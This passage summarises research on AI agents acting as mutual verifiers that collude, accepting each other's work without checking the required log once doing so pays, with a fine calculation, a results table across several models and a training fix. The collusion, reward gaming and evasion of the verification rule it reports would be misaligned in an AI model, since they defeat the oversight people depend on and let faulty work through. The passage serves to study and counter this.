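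A fine for approving bad work becomes less effective as the workers improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, an incorrect one loses one point, and accepting bad work costs an extra λ points. If a fraction p of all work is good, blind acceptance remains the better choice unless

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The extra fine must exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is good and 196 points when 99% is good. A fine for accepting without the log avoids this problem, but it requires a record of whether the log arrived.

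### Ending collusion that has already formed

Cahyono used a version of the same game to test whether agents would stop colluding once they had started. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories of collusion and continued each one under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
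|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine of ten points for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fine only cancelled the ten points for accepting good work, so a larger one might have had more effect. The explanation made a clear difference for GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models. Designs that assume agents will recalculate their interests as soon as a fine appears may therefore not work as intended.

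Replacing one colluder also had limited success. When rewards had stopped, the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When rewards continued and the newcomer ran a different model, collusion still returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

Some evidence also suggests that collusion is not a fixed habit. New agents began by following the rule, and pairs that never received a reward did not collude. Colluding agents began checking properly as soon as Cahyono made the rule workable by letting them exchange complete logs. In tests with planted faulty work, two of the models accepted none of it in 45 cases each, and the third accepted two of 45.

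Luo and colleagues trained the model itself, Qwen3.6-27B, with rewards that depended on whether the log had arrived rather than on whether a guess was right. Collusion fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, with no detectable loss of accuracy on the tasks. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, but the untrained one still did so in 69%. On an open network, each owner chooses which model to run, so one well-trained judge on a panel of three could be outvoted by two that approve work without checking.
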